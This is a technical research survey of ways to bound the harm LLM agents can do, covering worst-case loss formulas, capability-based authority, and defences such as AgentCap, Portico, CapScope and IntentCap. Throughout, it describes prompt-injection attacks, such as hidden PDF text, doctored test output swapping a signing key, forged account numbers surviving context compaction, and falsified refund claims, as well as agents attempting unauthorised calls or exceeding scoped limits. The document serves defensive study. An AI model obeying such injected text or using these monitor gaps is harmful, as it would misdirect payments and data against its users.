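Options trading is an extreme case. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a set price, so the seller of the put must buy at that price however far the shares have fallen. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes an agent that sells a put with a set price of $100 a share, buys another set at $95 as protection, and collects a net $1 a share. Its maximum loss is ($5 − $1) × 100 = $400. An attacker then publishes text that describes the protection as a drag on returns, and the agent leaves it out, which raises the maximum loss to $9,900. In both trades the agent sells one put and bets that the price will hold up, so a limit on the number of contracts sold would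 allow both. If the agent sells a call, which obliges it to deliver shares at a set price, and does not own the shares, the loss has no upper limit and *W*(*G*) is infinite.

Wang and Saxena scored 26 options-trading systems that use language models and judged that 13 could incur unlimited losses. Of the 22 systems that can place orders, ten enforced some limit outside the model before a trade, but only four calculated the maximum loss and enforced a limit on it. Wang and Saxena scored documented designs and picked nine of the 26 for variety, so the proportions are weak evidence about the market as a whole. More generally, the same agent code can have a limit on its losses with one account and none with another. The broker Alpaca rejects options sold without cover, whatever the agent requests. Two of the open-source tools lack this check, so an agent that uses them can do whatever the customer's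 account allows.

*Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026), which concerns cryptocurrency trading, gives a condition under which a limit on the size of a position can still limit loss. If each extra dollar of exposure can add at most *k* dollars of loss in one step, and the monitor keeps exposure at or below *B*, then the step can lose at most *kB* more than holding nothing would. With exposure capped at $10,000 and a *k* of 0.3, that is $3,000. But *k* is an assumption about the market, and the monitor cannot enforce it.

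Even for plain payments, the worst error depends on what the monitor counts. In Zheng and colleagues' main example, a payer approves four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units and names an alternative recipient for each, on condition that at most one payment goes to its alternative. The payer then decides to redirect the 12-unit payment, but the payments fall due before the monitor can verify that decision. A limit on the total sent to alternative recipients must be at least 12 units to let the agent make the correct change. Under a 12-unit limit, a hostile agent could pay 12 units to the original recipient and redirect all three 4-unit payments, sending 24 units to the wrong people. If the rule instead allows only one payment to an alternative, whatever its size, the worst error falls to 16 units.

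No rule can do better under these conditions. The agent could submit a plan that the payer did approve, in which one of the 4-unit payments goes to its alternative. That plan sends 16 units to the wrong people, and the monitor cannot tell it from the right one. Zheng and colleagues prove a general version. If a monitor must let every approved plan finish and cannot tell which plan is current, the worst loss is at least

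max Σ *w*(*e*), over payments *e* in plan *ν* but not in plan *ω*,

where *w*(*e*) is the amount of a payment and the maximum runs over all pairs of approved plans. So whenever a grant leaves a choice to the agent and the monitor cannot verify the right answer, the grant also permits the wrong one, and the formula gives the minimum cost of that in the worst case.

The better rule usually achieves a smaller reduction than the one third in the example, which Zheng and colleagues prove is the largest possible for four payments and one change. On batches of 16 to 64 payments with amounts adapted from an IBM simulator of bank transactions, the reduction was about 16 to 17%. On another set of 760 test cases, it was 2.7%.

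Limits on individual agents can also add up to more than an organization tolerates. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes fifty purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000, in a company that tolerates $250,000 of exposure a day. On most days the agents buy at different times, and their combined orders stay well below that. But when a supplier announces a price rise, every agent has a good reason to buy immediately. If each places one full order, the total is $2.5 million, ten times what the company tolerates, although every agent has kept to its own limit. The paper proposes a single ledger that counts the orders of all fifty.

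### Tools that combine

A combination of tools can do far more harm than the sum of what each could do alone. An agent that can only read customer records has no way to send them to anyone outside. An agent that can only send mail can send nonsense or insults, but it has no customer data to send. An agent with both tools can mail the records to anybody. If *A* and *B* are the two grants, *W*(*A* ∪ *B*) can be much larger than *W*(*A*) + *W*(*B*), and a reviewer who approves tools one by one never examines the sequence that does the damage. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes the same problem, in which each call is authorised but the calls together give the agent more than any single policy was meant to allow.

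The worst-case formula covers combinations because it takes the maximum over sequences, but examining those sequences is hard. With 20 tools there are 190 pairs and 3.2 million sequences of five calls, before counting the possible arguments. Information-flow labels remove the need to enumerate them, because the monitor blocks mail to anyone who isn't allowed to read the records.

Labels protect less when each piece of data is harmless by itself. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) studies cases in which an agent infers something private from several innocuous tool results. Intelligence analysts call this the mosaic effect. The leak happens during the agent's assigned task, without any attack. For example, an employee's calendar might show every third Thursday afternoon blocked, her expenses might show a taxi to the same street each time, and a map might show a cancer clinic there.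 A colleague who asks the agent to find a meeting time could then learn why she is busy on those Thursdays. If everyone in the office may read each item, the combined label also lets everyone read the inference.

Limiting how many messages an agent can send does not limit how much it can disclose. A database of 100,000 customers at 200 bytes each takes up 20 megabytes, which many mail systems accept as a single attachment, so an agent allowed one message a day can leak all of it on the first day. A monitor could limit bytes instead, but a short message can still do harm, since a password may have only sixteen characters.

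Some short strings carry authority of their own. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes a system in which a program on one machine refers to an object on another by an unguessable "Swiss number", and anyone who knows the number and the object's location can use the object. An agent that sends such a number to an outsider also gives away the use of everything the object can do, possibly long after the agent's own grant has ended. The recipient of a secret can copy it any number of times, whereas each payment reduces the balance available for the next.

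### Effects through other programs and people

A grant sets an agent's permissions, but the harm it can do depends on its authority, which includes what it can get people and other programs to do. Suppose the payments agent can also write to the finance team. It tells the finance manager that a supplier will withdraw a discount unless she pays a further $300,000 today. If she believes it and pays, the company loses three times the supposed ceiling, even though the monitor worked as designed. Similarly, if the agent may edit the supplier ledger, and a nightly job pays whatever the ledger lists as due, the limits on that job matter more than the limits on the agent.

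To include such effects in *L*(*h*), the company has to make an assumption about what the manager and the nightly job would do. If it assumes they will do anything the agent asks, the ceiling rises to everything they can reach, which may be the whole account. It could instead assume that the manager checks each request against an order, which gives a lower ceiling that is only as reliable as her checking.

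Miller and Shapiro analysed the same choice for ordinary programs. An analyst who works from permissions alone in effect assumes that every program is hostile and will pass on whatever access it has. The analyst then misses no danger that travels through permitted channels, but also rejects many arrangements that work. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with the caretaker, a small program that the computer scientist David Redell described in 1974. Alice wants to let Bob use Carol for a while. She gives Bob a caretaker rather than a direct reference to Carol, and the caretaker forwards his messages to Carol until Alice tells it to stop.

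The caretaker's few lines of code show that it won't give Bob direct access to Carol, so Alice can be sure of revoking his access. An analysis of permissions alone can't establish this, because the caretaker is permitted to give Bob direct access. Miller and Shapiro report that researchers were still calling revocation infeasible in capability systems decades after Redell, because they analysed permissions and ignored what programs like the caretaker do.

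The payments ceiling depends on the same kind of reasoning. The monitor needs access to the bank account to send payments. Judging by permissions alone, the agent can reach the monitor and the monitor can reach the account, so the agent's authority may extend to the full $2,000,000. The limit is $100,000 only if the monitor's code adds up the payments correctly and refuses them when it should. So even the worst-case argument assumes that a short program, which people can read and test, behaves correctly, though it assumes nothing about how the language model behaves.

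### A formal version

Miller arranges the possible limits in order. Let EA be the authority that a program will eventually have, BA a limit computed from permissions and the known behaviour of some programs, and TA a limit computed from permissions alone. Then

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

An analyst cannot compute EA in practice, because it depends on everything that every program will do. TA is easy to compute but often too large to be useful. Miller recommends BA, since any effect outside BA is also outside EA.

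*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) defines these informal ideas formally for a small programming language. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (Koepe, 2019) restates the definitions with a short example. An object *d* calls a method of *b* that changes *a*, so *d* has authority over *a* without permission to use it directly. Another object, *c*, holds a reference to *a*, but its method does nothing, so *c* has permission without authority. An analyst has to read *c*'s code to know that it lacks authority.

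Let *P* be a program, σ its current state and *B* a description of behaviour, which allows some steps and rules out others. *P* ⊆ *B* means that *B* allows every step *P* can take. The central result for any object *o* is

*P* ⊆ *B* ⟹ EA(*P*, σ, *o*) ⊆ BA(*B*, σ, *o*).

If the program fits the description, *o* can eventually affect only what the description would let it affect. The description can leave most of the program unspecified. For the payments agent, *B* could require the monitor to follow its code and let the planner produce any text. Every planner fits that description, including one that an attacker controls, so the result holds as long as the monitor is correct.

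The definitions fit agents imperfectly. Koepe defines authority as the ability to change an object. Under that definition, an agent that can mail a stranger has the same authority over the stranger's inbox whether or not the message contains a customer's records. The definition also yields only a set of objects, which can include a bank account but not an amount such as $100,000. Miller also leaves out covert channels, such as signals sent through timing.

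### What assumptions about a language model are worth

To bring the worst possible loss below $100,000 without cutting the grant, *B* would have to restrict the planner too, for example by stating that it never pays for goods that did not arrive. Alice can check the caretaker by reading its code, but the planner is a language model. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings that training produced, and nobody can currently read such a rule from them.

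Testing instead estimates how often an agent fails. If it handles 300 test invoices without a wrong payment, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar invoices is below about 1%. But *P* ⊆ *B* allows no exceptions, so even an error rate of 0.01% does not satisfy it. The estimate also applies only to similar invoices, and an attacker can keep writing different ones. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a single attack attempt usually failed, but a hundred attempts produced at least one success more than half the time.

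*SoK* (2025), a survey of authorisation in language-model agents, goes further and argues that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance, because predicting whether an agent will take a given action on an arbitrary input is equivalent to the halting problem. That is the problem of determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve in every case. This argument seems too strong. The halting problem concerns programs that may run forever, and an operator can cap the number of steps an agent takes. Estimating how often an agent will take an action also doesn't require predicting each case, just as insurers can price fire cover without knowing which houses will burn. The real difficulty is that the agent's inputs change, and some come from people searching for a failure.

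Evidence about a model's behaviour can support a lower estimate of *q*, the chance that a run does harm, but not a lower *W*(*G*). A lower *q* is still very useful. For a company that runs thousands of small tasks, it may reduce losses more than any further cut to the grant.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies groups of agents in which one agent can technically act on another's resources. It focuses on behaviour, arguing that an agent should respect its assigned scope even where its permissions allow more. It assumes that matching permissions to individual tasks "is not achievable in real systems". That looks too pessimistic for supplier payments, where a grant with a list, two limits and an end date already fits the task fairly closely. It is more plausible for an agent that maintains a shared codebase, where a useful change and a harmful one may need the same right to edit the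 same file.

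## How narrowly authority can be granted in practice

Most software holds far more authority than it uses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test code), 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. Popular tools for building agents have a similar problem, because their default settings limit little beyond which functions an agent can call.

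### What agent frameworks allow by default

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public source code of three such tools. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The audit examined whether anything checks the argument values in a model's tool call against a policy before the call runs.

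All three let the developer choose which tools the agent has. The paper calls this "capability gating", although it involves no capabilities in Hardy's sense. By default, nothing limits the agent to particular argument values. LangChain usually checks that the arguments have the right form, but an attacker's account number would pass that check. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the key that the agent uses, but within those restrictions it passes on whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplies.

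To confirm this, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a mock merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change, and so did LlamaIndex in a companion test. Mellafe Zuvic's monitor, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list. The test shows how a framework handles a bad call, but because the call was fixed in advance, it doesn't measure how often models make one. In separate simulated attacks, 12 cheaper models attempted unauthorised calls 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

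The audit covers only defaults and public code. Developers can add their own approval steps or checks, and Stripe's remote service may have others. Such checks need to be written carefully. An early version of ScopeGate refused any amount greater than a ceiling, but it accepted the special value NaN ("not a number") because NaN is not greater than anything.

### From a tool to a single call

A grant can be much narrower than a list of tools. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that authorises each call separately. In their sample banking policy, the rule for `send_money` sets these limits:

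| What the rule limits | Setting |
|---|---|
| Resource | Transfers from the bank account |
| Argument | The recipient must appear in trusted text |
| Number of uses | One |
| Time | 30 seconds |
| Purpose | Paying a bill or sending a payment |
| Earlier steps | The agent must already hold permission to read the balance |

Under this rule, the invoice agent would pay the printing firm as follows:

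1. The planner proposes the payment and declares a purpose, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine outside the model checks seven conditions. The agent must not be suspended, the policy must list the tool and permit the declared purpose, and the recipient must come from a trusted source. The agent must also have a high enough trust score, hold permission for the required earlier steps, and hold nothing that the policy forbids it to combine with this payment.
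3. If all seven conditions hold, the engine issues a signed token, a digital pass for this agent, session, action and resource.
4. A gateway in front of the bank tool checks the signature, the expiry time, the remaining uses and whether anyone has revoked the token. It also checks that the right agent is using the token for the right action, and then forwards the call.

The declared purpose offers little protection against a hostile planner, which can always claim to be paying a bill. The check on the recipient is stronger. AgentCap refuses an account number that appears only in untrusted text, such as the body of an invoice, but accepts one that also appears in the bookkeeper's request. The limit on uses only counts calls, and the policy language has no field for a maximum amount, so a company would still need separate limits like those behind the $100,000 ceiling.

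The trust score starts at 0.8 by default and falls by 30% after each refusal or abnormal result. Three in a row bring it to 0.27, and AgentCap suspends the agent. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample rule requires a score of 0.8 to send money. If a company used that rule with these defaults, one refusal would leave the agent at 0.56, and it would need 79 normal results before it could send money again. A stranger whose invoice causes one refused call could therefore stop all payments for a while.

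An agent can pass a weakened form of its token to a helper. Let *a* be the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of uses, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further hand-offs allowed. The helper's token, marked with primes, must satisfy

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

Under the rule, no chain of helpers can gain authority or go on forever. However, an agent cannot narrow the resource when it delegates, for example from a whole folder to one file.

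Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap once on each of 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, a similar benchmark:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without / with AgentCap | Utility under attack without / with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% / 5.1% | 73.6% / 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% / 0% | 75.7% / 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% / 8.6% | 74.1% / 62.2% |
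| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% / 0% | 73.0% / 65.4% |

Without attacks, AgentCap reduced utility by between 3.1 and 11.7 percentage points. Its checks each took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies from the benchmark's tool descriptions and list of user tasks. They finished the policies before testing and included no rules about particular attacks, but they knew every task the agent would have to do, which the owner of a real agent seldom does. Even with that knowledge, some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because nobody had marked an argument as sensitive or a field as untrusted. Others required only a written reply, which a monitor of tool calls doesn't cover.

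### Authority that outlives its need

A token that expires after 30 seconds suits a payment, but a coding agent may need access to a file for an unpredictable length of time. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies access that an agent keeps after the reason for it is gone. It proposes a monitor, Portico, that grants access for part of a task and withdraws it when that part is finished.

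In the main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from `api.py` into `serialization.py`. A contract written in advance gives it access to `api.py` and the related test from the start. The contract also lists `serialization.py` as a file the agent may request, and forbids access to some nearby packaging notes. When the agent tries to read the notes, Portico blocks it. When it requests `serialization.py`, Portico issues handles, references that let it read and write the file. The agent makes its edit and the tests pass. Portico then cancels the handles before the planner's next step and rejects any call that reuses them.

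In Portico, only events outside the model, such as a test that the monitor ran or a person's approval, can end or renew access. Portico ignores any statement by the planner that it has finished or still needs the file.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that gave the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. The planner was Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight model. Both versions completed all ten runs of one test. After each run, the version without withdrawal let the agent reread the file, while Portico refused. In six cases where a script tried to write through an old handle, the comparison version allowed every write and Portico allowed none. These tests confirm that withdrawal works as designed, but they don't show how often an agent would misuse old access, because Santos-Grueiro set up the reuse deliberately.

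Agents also complete fewer tasks when their access is tightly restricted. On 37 coding tasks with five runs each, agents with a fixed list of allowed tools completed 97% of runs. Agents restricted to the contract's initial files completed 21%, and Portico's temporary grants raised that to 87%. On real code repositories, Portico completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while a version that never withdrew access completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to contracts that ended access too early or gave no way to regain it, and to planners that did not request it again.

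In 17 scenarios designed to tempt the agent to exceed its limits, agents with the fixed list broke the contract in 82% of runs, and agents under Portico never did. Portico's result was almost inevitable, because the contract it enforced also defined what counted as a violation.

Cancelling an agent's handle to a file doesn't erase what the agent has already read. The file's contents may still be in the conversation, and the agent can send them anywhere its remaining tools allow.

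### A separate grant for each agent

A grant shared by several agents has to cover everything that any of them needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a harness (the software around a model) that avoids this by keeping separate permissions for each coding agent.

Before any agent opens a file, a language model reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns this prediction into a fixed limit on the agents' authority. An orchestrator agent then gives each helper part of that authority. For example, a runner may run the tests, and a patcher may edit source files. The code drops any request that exceeds the limit. It also checks each part of a command separately, so permission to run the test program `pytest` does not cover a second command chained after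 it.

In one example, a doctored test prints a message that a signing key has changed and should be replaced in `keys.py`. The new key belongs to the attacker. A single policy for the whole task would let the runner make this edit, because the repair requires permission to edit source files. Under CapScope, the runner reads the message but cannot write to any file.

Bouras and colleagues tested five small Python repairs with the model qwen3.5-flash. They placed injected instructions in five different locations and ran each combination three times:

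| Authority of the agents | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One general list of banned actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for each task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of banned actions made almost no difference, because the attacks were requests for ordinary project work. Granting authority separately for each subtask prevented most of the attacks that a single policy for the whole task had allowed. The three attacks it didn't prevent all came through AGENTS.md, an instruction file in the project. Bouras and colleagues explain that a grant can be wider than its subtask needs, and that injected text can influence how the orchestrator divides the authority.

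Runs with CapScope took more than twice as long as unrestricted ones, partly because the model often repeated requests that CapScope had refused. Two of the seven failed repairs happened because the predicted ceiling left out permission to edit the source.

Permission to run tests is also broader than it looks, because `pytest` executes the project's own code. A deceived patcher could write harmful code that the runner then executes. To contain this, Bouras and colleagues rely on a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a running program can reach.

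### Letting each source decide only certain things

The grant for a call can also depend on where each part of it came from. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) propose IntentCap, a system that distinguishes four sources: the user's request, workflow instructions, tool descriptions, and what the agent observes as it works. Each source may fill in only certain fields of a grant.

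For example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open an issue (a request for work) in a named GitHub repository. Hidden text in one PDF names a different repository. The PDFs may supply the issue's text, but the repository's name must match a passage in the user's request. A language model drafts the grant, and fixed code checks the name before the call runs. The same check would catch accidental errors, such as an agent mistaking a table heading for a repository name.

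IntentCap wrongly accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and it passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on legitimate actions. When Zheng, Zhang and Mao merged the four sources into a single trusted one, the checker wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. They tested the system on recorded events and have not yet measured delays, attack success with live agents, or how it handles attacks designed to defeat it. Even with IntentCap, a false figure in one of the PDFs would still reach the correct repository.

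### Who writes the grant

These systems enforce a policy that someone has to write, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes writing it as an unsolved problem. A language model can do many different jobs, so the access it needs depends on the request.

Timing makes it harder to grant authority narrowly. Before the agent starts, a policy's author can rely on trusted information but has to guess what the task will require. Once the agent is working, the author knows more about the task, but some of that knowledge may come from an attacker's document.

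People seem reluctant to commit in advance to what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, and others relied on a model to review them. A separate group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

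The people who set rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points below individual approval and 14.5 below the model's review. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. The broad categories probably contributed, since a rule about spending does not separate a purchase the user wanted from one they didn't.

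A grant that is too narrow also leads to requests for more authority. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably reasonable, but a narrow grant protects much less if people widen it out of habit.

A model can write a new policy for every task, but it makes mistakes. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that when a model wrote access rules in a single attempt, 62.5% of the rules meant to forbid something were wrong. Some passed every syntax check but blocked nothing. The ownership condition was missing from 60% of the rules that needed one. Another error gave every nurse access that was meant only for "the assigned nurse". The paper uses these results as a baseline for its own method, so a more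 careful process may do better.

Models also misjudge which permissions agents need. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites research in which coding agents left out necessary permissions and included unnecessary ones, and orchestrating models gave their helpers too much access to a workspace. *ActGov* (2026) therefore lets a model propose rules but uses a solver to look for gaps and conflicts in them. It also uses records of normal tasks to find rules that are too strict, and observed attacks to find missing conditions.

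Training can make a planner use less of its authority. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), training a small model on 1,500 tasks cut its excess-authority errors from 4.56% to 0.79%. This makes misuse less likely but does not lower the worst case. Someone also had to define in advance how much authority was sufficient for each task.

### When a summary speaks for the user

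An attacker may also mislead the model that writes the policy. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, because an injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the rule meant to stop it. Progent and CapScope reduce this danger by having a model write the initial policy before the agent reads anything untrusted. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows how untrusted text can still enter the policy in a long session.

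When a conversation becomes too long for a model to process, the agent's software replaces earlier parts with a model-written summary, a process called compaction. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and every time the software inserted the summary as a message from the user. A policy writer that reads the latest user message would treat everything in the summary as the user's request, including any details that came from a stranger's document.

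Progent normally writes one policy per session. With that policy, the agent completed a later task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request. In one test of the per-request version, the user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice comes from an attacker and states a different account number as plain information. After compaction replaces the conversation with a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. The policy written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases. When the same model wrote the policy from the user's own messages, the policy never allowed that payment.

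A better summary does not solve this problem. Two newer models flagged nearly every injected instruction that they kept in a summary, but they rarely flagged a false account number that looked like ordinary data. Let *p*_L be the chance that a policy allows payment to an account from a legitimate notice, and *p*_A the same chance for a forged notice. Fei and colleagues prove that, for any method that sees only the text and not who wrote it,

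*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A),

where TV is the statistical distance between the texts the method sees in the two cases. If the forgery matches a real notice perfectly, the distance is zero, and the method accepts both equally often.

Fei and colleagues instead give the policy writer only the user's own messages, each with a cryptographic tag that the software adds when the message arrives. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy permits nothing. In 40 attacked episodes, no attack succeeded while the agent worked from the summary. Verification took at most 0.4 milliseconds per request. But if the user tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, the safety of the payment still depends on the notice.

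### The smallest grant that still works

How small a grant can be depends on what its author knows. Let *X* be the set of situations that the agent might face, and *S*(*x*) the sequences of actions that complete the task properly in situation *x*. If *H*(*G*) is again everything that the monitor allows under grant *G*, the grant is sufficient only if

*H*(*G*) ∩ *S*(*x*) ≠ ∅ for every *x* in *X*.

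The grant must include at least one good way to do the task in each situation. If the monitor can't detect whether the printing firm's paper has arrived, a grant that allows the payment when the paper has arrived also allows it when the paper hasn't.

AgentCap and Portico narrow grants by issuing them later, when they have to cover fewer possible situations. AgentCap waits for a particular call, and Portico for a particular part of the task. With similar methods, a company could give the invoice agent a token for one payment of 1,840 euros to the printing firm, valid for 30 seconds. A grant can hardly be narrower and still let the agent pay this invoice. But if the paper was never delivered, the token authorises a payment that should not be made. To prevent that, someone would have to check the delivery before issuing the token, and that check is the part of the job that requires judgement.

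Code edits are even harder to separate into permitted and forbidden actions. One repair in the CapScope tests corrects a faulty comparison in `fees.py`, which calculates fees. A patcher needs permission to edit that file, and a one-character change could either correct the fee or overcharge customers. Even permission to edit only that line would allow both.

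## Manipulation that stays inside the agent's authority

An outsider who wants to misuse an agent's authority doesn't have to enlarge it. If the agent may already pay suppliers, issue refunds or edit a file, he only has to influence how it does so. He can do this by four routes:

- He puts false data in an argument that the task needs, such as the amount on an invoice.
- He supplies data that steers the agent down one branch of its plan when it should have taken another.
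- He writes or replaces a document that the user has told the agent to follow.
- He gets the agent to deliver misleading text to a person, who then acts on it with her own authority.

None of these attacks adds to the authority the agent was given, and researchers have tested them less than attacks that try to. Narisetty and colleagues, whose adaptive attack failed against Progent, did not try an attack confined to tools the agent was already authorised to use, but name it as their next study. Their tests without any defence hint that such attacks matter. Injections never succeeded on the office tasks in their sample. In the run they examined, the user had only asked for a summary, and the model read the injected instruction and ignored it. In banking and Slack, where the user had asked for an action, injections succeeded 19% and 58% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the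 injected action "rides along on the agent's own action".

### An invoice altered from $1,200 to $4,900

The company described earlier lets its agent pay 40 approved suppliers up to $5,000 at a time. One supplier delivers $1,200 worth of paper, but somebody changes the total on its invoice to $4,900 before the invoice reaches the company. The invoice contains no hidden text or instructions.

The agent reads the invoice and proposes to pay the supplier $4,900. The supplier is on the list and the amount is below the limit, so a rule like Progent's allows the call. CaMeL also allows it, once it has the exception it needs to pay any invoice at all. A single-use token would carry the wrong amount. The source of the amount isn't suspicious either, since an invoice is the right place to find what a supplier is charging.

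The grant still limits the harm. The account number comes from the company's ledger, so the extra $3,700 goes to the real supplier, and the company knows whom to ask for it back. The person who gains is probably someone at the supplier.

A check against the purchase order stops the payment. The purchase order is the company's own record of what it agreed to buy and at what price, and suppliers cannot edit it. Let *T*(*o*) be the total of order *o*, and *P*(*o*) the amount that the company has already paid against it. The monitor allows a payment of *a* only if

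*P*(*o*) + *a* ≤ *T*(*o*).

Here *T*(*o*) is $1,200 and *P*(*o*) is zero, so the monitor refuses $4,900 but would accept $1,200. If the rule left out *P*(*o*), the supplier could send the correct invoice four times and collect $4,800. The rule runs outside the model, and it works however convincing the invoice looks.

But "pay approved suppliers up to $5,000" doesn't imply that an order exists or that its total should limit the payment. Whoever wrote the rule had to foresee that an invoice might be wrong, know of an independent record, and work out how the invoice should match it.

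Whoever writes the rule also has to decide what to do when the invoice and the purchase order differ for innocent reasons. If the rule tolerates an extra 5% for delivery charges, the supplier can add $60 to this invoice. An electricity bill has no purchase order, so it needs a different rule, perhaps a comparison with earlier months. Each rule covers the kinds of falsehood its author had in mind. A supplier who bills the right amount for paper that never arrived passes this check, which is why accountants compare the invoice with the delivery record as well as the order.

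### False claims about a task in progress

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. It has 90 cases: 28 for a company's office assistant, 31 for a bot that maintains a software project, and 31 for an agent that settles disputes in an online marketplace. The attacker is always a legitimate participant, such as a vendor or a buyer, who can write only where that role normally allows.

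In one case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. Since the agent is supposed to issue a refund, the attack only has to change the amount.

Zhang and colleagues define prompt injection more broadly than this report has. They count text as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine, whether or not it reads like an instruction. A false claim from a source that has that authority is misinformation, which their benchmark excludes. The altered invoice is therefore misinformation, but it would be an injection if the user had told the agent to take the amount from the purchase order.

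So in every benchmark case, the agent can look up the answer in a record or procedure that outranks the attacker's claim. That makes the cases easier than an altered invoice with nothing to compare it to. It is not always obvious which cases qualify. Two reviewers disagreed on about 15% of the 111 original cases over whether the request settled the decision and the attack contradicted it. The researchers revised or discarded the doubtful cases.

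Each attack targets one of six things the agent might believe. The table gives the version of each attack for the refund case. Its last two columns give average success across all cases, without a defence and with DRIFT's isolator, which uses a language model to find and remove suspected injections.

| Target of the false text | Claim in the refund case | No defence | Isolator |
|---|---|---|---|
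| Objective | Issue a refund of $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Decision rule | Policy adds a $175 repair cost to refunds | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | A smaller refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | The system cannot process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Meaning of an observation | The displayed $899.99 leaves out the repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Current state | The authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

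The isolator works well on text that gives orders and much less well on text that misstates a fact. In detailed logs for two models, it completely removed about four in five attacks on the objective, but only about three in ten attacks on observations or the current state.

In a dispute over a used camera advertised at 20 frames a second, the buyer measured a burst rate of 8.2, which counts as objective evidence under the platform's rules. None of the five models obeyed when the seller's evidence included a direct order to deny the refund, but three denied it when the evidence described an invented test at the manufacturer's service centre that found no fault.

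The five models were GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of Claude Sonnet (4 and 4.5), all of which now have successors. Each faced 1,433 attacks under every defence, including one attack per case that combined several kinds of claim. Each also did the 90 tasks without an attack. Averaged over the models, the results were:

| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Utility without attacks |
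|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as data | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, isolator only | Removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | Also checks calls against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Applies rules to tools and arguments | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Releases a call only if the request or unsuspicious content supports it | 9.8% | 78.9% |
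| CaMeL | Requires recipients, amounts and similar values to come from trusted fields | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent, which did well on AgentDojo, made almost no difference here. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a reduction of 4.0 percentage points to an increase of 0.6. For the two models with detailed logs, it blocked only 8 of the 116 harmful calls the agents attempted. All eight blocks came from conditions on arguments. The list of permitted tools blocked none because the task required the tool that the attack misused.

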